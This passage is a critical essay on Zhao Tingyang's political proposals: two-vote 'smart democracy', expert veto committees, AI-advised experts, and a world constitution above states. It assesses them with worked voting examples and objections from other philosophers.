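Zhao thinks it may be too late to restrain a superintelligence once it exists, so the restraint has to apply beforehand to every company and government that might build one. This is why he looks for an authority above them all.

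## Zhao's remedies: expert vetoes in democracy and a world system above states

Zhao proposes two remedies for the power he describes. The first, smart democracy, would change how a country votes and let experts block what voters choose. The second is a world constitution that would bind companies and governments no single country can control. He wants expert vetoes in both, so any weakness in the first remedy also affects the second.

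### One vote for and one against

In a smart democracy, each person would have one vote in favour and one against, and could use both, either or neither. The candidate or proposal with the highest net approval, which is the percentage in favour minus the percentage against, would win. In Zhao's example, 51 percent of voters support A and 31 percent oppose it, so its net approval is 20. Only 41 percent support B, but 11 percent oppose it, so B wins with a net approval of 30. If two options had the same net approval, the one with more votes in favour would win.

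Zhao argues that people should be able to vote against what they dislike, because their dislikes often concern threats to safety or freedom. People tend to face the same threats, whereas their desires conflict. If each person could have only one vote, he would make it a negative one. He expects candidates to drop extreme demands for fear of negative votes.

A 2016 mathematical paper, *Electoral competition under best-worst voting rules*, gives this hope some support. In its model, candidates choose their positions strategically, and each voter votes for their favorite candidate and against their least favorite. Except in three-candidate races, candidates spread out only if a positive vote counts for more than a negative one. Zhao counts them equally, so in this model candidates under his rule would end up at the same position.

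Real voters might use their negative votes tactically. Suppose two large parties have 45 percent support each and an obscure candidate has 10 percent. Supporters of each large party vote against the other, the only rival they fear, and the remaining 10 percent split their negative votes equally between the two. Each large party then has a net approval of 45 − 50 = −5, and the obscure candidate, whom nobody took seriously enough to vote against, wins with 10 − 0 = 10.

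Zhao argues for the rule mainly through a choice between two plans. Plan A gives everyone a benefit of N. Plan B gives N + 1 to 51 percent of the people and N − 1 to the other 49 percent. He thinks B would almost certainly win an ordinary vote because most people are selfish. He also thinks a negative vote could help protect the minority, but whether it does depends on who uses it.

| Who votes against the rival plan | Net approval of A | Net approval of B | Winner |
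|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 49 − 51 = −2 | 51 − 49 = 2 | B |
| Only the 49 percent whom B harms | 49 − 0 = 49 | 51 − 49 = 2 | A |
| The 49 percent, and most of B's supporters (46 percent of all voters) | 49 − 46 = 3 | 51 − 49 = 2 | A |

If all voters also vote against the plan they oppose, the new rule changes nothing, because every vote for one plan comes with a vote against the other. For A to win, more than 4 percent of all voters must support B but not vote against A. At exactly 4 percent the plans tie, and B wins because it has more votes in favour.

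Four percent is a small share, which helps Zhao's case. A harms nobody, so some of B's supporters might be reluctant to vote against it. But Zhao predicted that B would win an ordinary vote because people put their own interest above principle. Selfish supporters of B would vote against A, since doing so helps B and has no downside for them. The rule therefore protects the minority only if the majority is a little less selfish than Zhao assumes.

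Zhao also recognizes that every candidate could end up with negative net approval. He asked the American philosopher Roger Ames whether Donald Trump would have won in 2016 under the two-vote rule. Ames thought Trump would probably have lost, but that the other candidate would have had negative net approval too, and asked whether that would count as a win. Zhao says such a result would defeat the purpose of democracy, but he doesn't say whether the winner would take office. He regards the rule as only a first step, because it can record what people want but not whether what they want is wise.

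### Two committees with a veto

Zhao takes the second step from the *Book of Documents*, one of the oldest Chinese classics. In its "Great Plan" chapter, the sage Jizi advises the first Zhou king to settle difficult matters of state with five votes. The king, the ministers and the common people have one vote each, and two divinations supply the other two. If both divinations are unfavourable, the king must not act, even if all three human votes are in favour. If only one is unfavourable, he may risk the plan at home but not abroad. The Zhou never adopted the scheme.

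Zhao argues that diviners were the respected experts of their time. He drops the king and the ministers, keeps the people's vote, and replaces the divinations with a committee of scientists and a committee of humanities scholars. After the public has chosen, each committee votes on whether the choice is feasible. If only one committee rejects the choice, the proposal has to wait until conditions are right. If both reject it, the public must come up with another plan. Committee members may not hold important government posts and must publish their finances.

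Zhao admits that he proposes two committees mainly out of respect for Jizi. *Rumo a uma democracia esperta* (Zhao, 2024), a later version published in Brazil, has only one, which includes scientists, philosophers, economists and historians. With a single committee, disagreement between committees can no longer postpone a proposal without defeating it.

Zhao says the people decide what is desirable and the committees decide what is feasible, but the two are often hard to separate in public spending. Suppose the town with the transport vote chooses the tram. Engineers can work out whether the hill is too steep and what the line would cost. But whether the town can afford it depends on what else people are willing to give up, such as the public swimming pool. A committee that called the tram unaffordable might in fact be deciding that the pool matters more.

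The humanities committee is especially hard to justify on Zhao's own terms. He writes that the humanities and social sciences have few universal truths of the kind found in mathematics and science. Yet this committee could delay a proposal for decades, because he sets no deadline and doesn't say who decides when conditions are right.

The veto may also fail to solve the problem Zhao designed it for. If the decoration videos persuade the town to widen the road instead, the committees should approve the plan, because widening a road is feasible and how the majority came about makes no difference. In the 2024 version, Zhao asks the experts to judge whether a choice is rationally acceptable as well as practical. That might let them block the plan, but they would then be judging what is desirable, which he had reserved for the people.

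### Choosing and installing the experts

Hanafi asked Zhao who would nominate the experts, and pointed out that experts often divide along political lines. Zhao replied that there was no perfect solution. He would rely on reputation, for example by choosing leading scientists who have won important prizes. He accepted that they would have political leanings but hoped they would be honest, and he thought there were ways to cut secret financial links. He conceded that reputations can be wrong, but said that knowledge is still better than ignorance.

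A prize in physics is good evidence that someone understands physics, but weak evidence of their judgement on pensions or schools, and most proposals involve several fields at once. Prize juries would also become politically important, because their choices would help decide who could block a law. Parties and companies that now try to influence elections would have a new reason to try to influence juries.

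In *Which Political System Is Appropriate for China?*, Zhang and Bell (2025) debate whether leaders should come to power through elections or through superior ability and virtue. Zhao tries to combine the two. He told Hanafi that his model was about 50 percent modern democracy, 30 percent Jizi and 20 percent Plato's philosopher king. The summary of Zhao's *Prêts pour la "démocratie intelligente" ?* (2023), an article in the French magazine *Philosophie*, includes the question of whether this is still democracy.

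The scheme is less democratic than its proportions make it sound. The committees cannot propose anything, but Zhao gives them the "ultimate power" over public choices. Constitutional courts can also overturn popular decisions, but the public or its representatives can usually amend the constitution. Zhao offers no way to overrule a knowledge committee.

In his introduction to Zhao's essay, Ownby asks what could replace the publicracy with neutral committees. A country would presumably have to vote on such a large change, and the groups that profit from manufactured opinion would campaign against it. If voters could still be persuaded to approve it, public opinion would be less captured than Zhao claims. If they couldn't, somebody would have to impose the committees without their consent, and a government strong enough to do that could also choose the members. Ownby notes that one might see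 the Communist Party as playing the committees' role in China, except that people there do not vote to set the agenda.

### AI as the committees' adviser

Zhao expects AI to make the committees wiser. In the 2021 essay, he imagines AI systems that hold a constantly updated encyclopedia of all disciplines, which would make experts less biased towards their own. He told Hanafi that "super AI" might one day work with human minds and be less ideological. This is difficult to reconcile with his advice in the 2026 Guangming Daily interview to develop only specialised AI and leave decisions to humans, because an AI that advises on every discipline would be highly general.

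Suppose a geologist on the science committee has to judge the tram plan. She understands the ground under the tracks but not the passenger forecasts, so she asks an AI system to summarise them. For the same reason, she is unlikely to notice a mistake in the summary. After fifty good summaries, she may stop looking for mistakes. She would then be taking ready-made opinions from a convenient service, much as Zhao says the public does, except that she could block the town's decision.

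The company running the system could influence her without paying her, so her published finances would not show the influence. Zheng also points out that control over AI is highly concentrated while its users are scattered. If committees in many countries consulted the same few systems, one error or deliberate change could affect decisions in all of them.

Still, a committee can resist dependence more easily than millions of people reading a feed. Its members could write down their own judgement before reading the machine's, compare systems from rival companies, and publish their questions and the answers for outsiders to check. Zhao proposes none of these rules. Without them, the committee that is supposed to guard against the dependence he fears could itself come to depend on AI.

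### A constitution above states

Even a perfect smart democracy would have no power over a company or laboratory abroad. In the Berlin discussion recorded by Zhao and colleagues, Zhao proposed a new layer of institutions above existing states, with its own constitution. It would deal with worldwide problems such as AI, gene technology, the internet, nuclear weapons and global finance. He also wanted smart democracy to support this world constitution, so that knowledge would help determine its content.

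Zhao counts the internet and AI among both the material conditions for tianxia and the dangers that make it necessary. These two roles are hard to separate. An authority that banned a dangerous kind of AI would have to know what large data centres worldwide were running. It could use the same access to read private messages or track its critics, so people would have more to fear from it as it became better at enforcing the constitution.

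Luise Müller asked what would make everyone keep to the rules. She compared cooperation to a hunt in which each person can catch a hare alone, but only a group can catch a stag. She asked whether Zhao wanted a central power to punish people who went after hares, or was relying on altruism. Zhao answered that stable rules come from either mature customs or a strong authority, and that altruism is too rare to depend on. He admitted that he lacked the wisdom to offer a practical strategy.

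How much force the authority needs depends on what countries can gain by breaking the rules. Suppose, with invented figures, two countries must each decide whether to stop a risky AI project. If both stop, each gets 4. If both continue, each gets 2, and a country that stops alone gets 0. If continuing alone is worth 3, each country would prefer to stop if it knows the other has stopped, so reliable inspections could be enough. If continuing alone is worth 6, each will continue whatever the other does, unless it faces a penalty of more than 2. An authority above states would then be very useful, but it would have to be strong enough to punish a country like the United States or China.

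Zhao doesn't want anyone to create tianxia by force. According to Asian Review of Books' *“Redefining a Philosophy for World Governance” by Zhao Tingyang*, he thinks it can only arise organically, but he doesn't explain how to get there. The reviewer compares the goal to the relationship between Sussex and Kent, two English counties that nobody now expects to go to war. Such a shared identity took centuries to develop, while a dangerous technology might spread in a few years.

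### The common good and the platform test

A world authority would also have to decide what purpose its rules should serve. Robin Celikates, a philosopher in Berlin, asked who would define humanity's common interest, and argued that defining it is itself a political act. Zhao replied that he would rather start from what allows different peoples to exist together than from anyone's political or ethical values. That standard would rule out a plan that destroyed a country, but it would not help the authority choose between banning and licensing a technology if every country could survive either decision.

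Müller raised a related problem when she asked what baseline would determine whether someone had gained. The answer matters for Zhao's principle of Confucian improvement, which in the 2021 essay also requires that each party lose only when the other loses. A video platform funded by advertisements seems to pass this test as long as its users enjoy the videos, but it fails if a user keeps watching until two in the morning and is exhausted at work, because the company earns even more while she loses.

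She might insist that the late night was worth it. The platform passes more easily if gaining means getting what she wants than if it means getting what is good for her, which somebody else may have to judge. The company could avoid some of this difficulty by charging users only if they still thought, three months later, their time had been well spent. Its income would then depend much more closely on their benefit.

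Even this would link only the company and its users. Zhao's principle requires everyone to gain, and a local newspaper that lost its advertisers to the platform would be worse off. A world authority that applied the principle this strictly would have to forbid almost any new product that took customers from an old one. It could avoid this by counting only the platform and its users, but then it would ignore the harm to everyone else.

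Passing the test also would not show that the arrangement was just. Walter Pfannkuche, a philosopher from Kassel, pointed out in Berlin that a capitalist can pursue his own goals by giving others jobs and income without making society just. Zhao agreed that his principle could not guarantee a fully just society, but said it was better than other standards for improving welfare.

### Despotism in the name of tianxia

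Stefan Gosepath's warning about domination that an ideology makes look legitimate also applies to a world authority. Such an authority could present every order as good for humanity, and people would need to be able to judge that claim for themselves. Gosepath doubted that Confucian thought left much room for such judgment, because it treats the ruler as a father who knows what is best for the family. He asked why people who know enough to judge their ruler should have to obey one. As Zhao and colleagues report, Zhao agreed that hierarchy was a serious problem in Confucian ethics and said he wanted to remove it from tianxia.

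Zhao's knowledge committees bring some of it back, and he gives the public no way to vote them out. He could answer that people don't need to be experts to judge experts, as a patient can notice a treatment isn't working without having studied medicine, but that patient can go to another doctor.

The philosopher Sun Xiangchen argued that Chinese rulers from the Qin and Han dynasties onward had used tianxia as a name for despotism. He expected any real tianxia to be more despotic than the ideal. Zhao replied that his theory didn't depend on what had happened under the Zhou, because philosophers develop great ideas and leave the facts of the past to historians. Zhao also said that the first Qin emperor had wanted to restore the tianxia system, until his minister Li Si persuaded him that he would have more actual power over a smaller, centralised state.

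That story supports Sun. As Zhao describes them, the Zhou were too weak to rule by force, whereas the Qin chose control once they were strong enough. A world authority able to monitor every data centre would be much more like the Qin, so it would need limits that the Zhou, already limited by their weakness, did not.

Hopwood-Phillips (2025) directs the charge at China in particular. *Why “All Under Heaven” is Wrong*, a China Books Review article reviewing another of Zhao's books, describes tianxia as an apology for Chinese exceptionalism. Hopwood-Phillips writes that Zhao rejects accusations of Sinocentrism and authoritarianism but won't admit that a world system with both features would be terrible. In this reading, China promises only never to be immoral, which amounts to never doing anything it can't justify to itself.

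A government's use of an idea doesn't prove the idea wrong, and Zhao said in Berlin that the theorist of tianxia could just as well have come from Liechtenstein or Brazil. His version of the Golden Rule would also forbid a powerful state from judging its own conduct. He told Hanafi that he would rewrite the rule so that we never do to others what they would not like us to do to them, which would let the people affected decide what counts as harm.

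This would protect a small country only if its people had some way to refuse the world authority's demands. Zhao's negative vote would not be enough, because a few million votes against would hardly change a count of the whole world's net approval.
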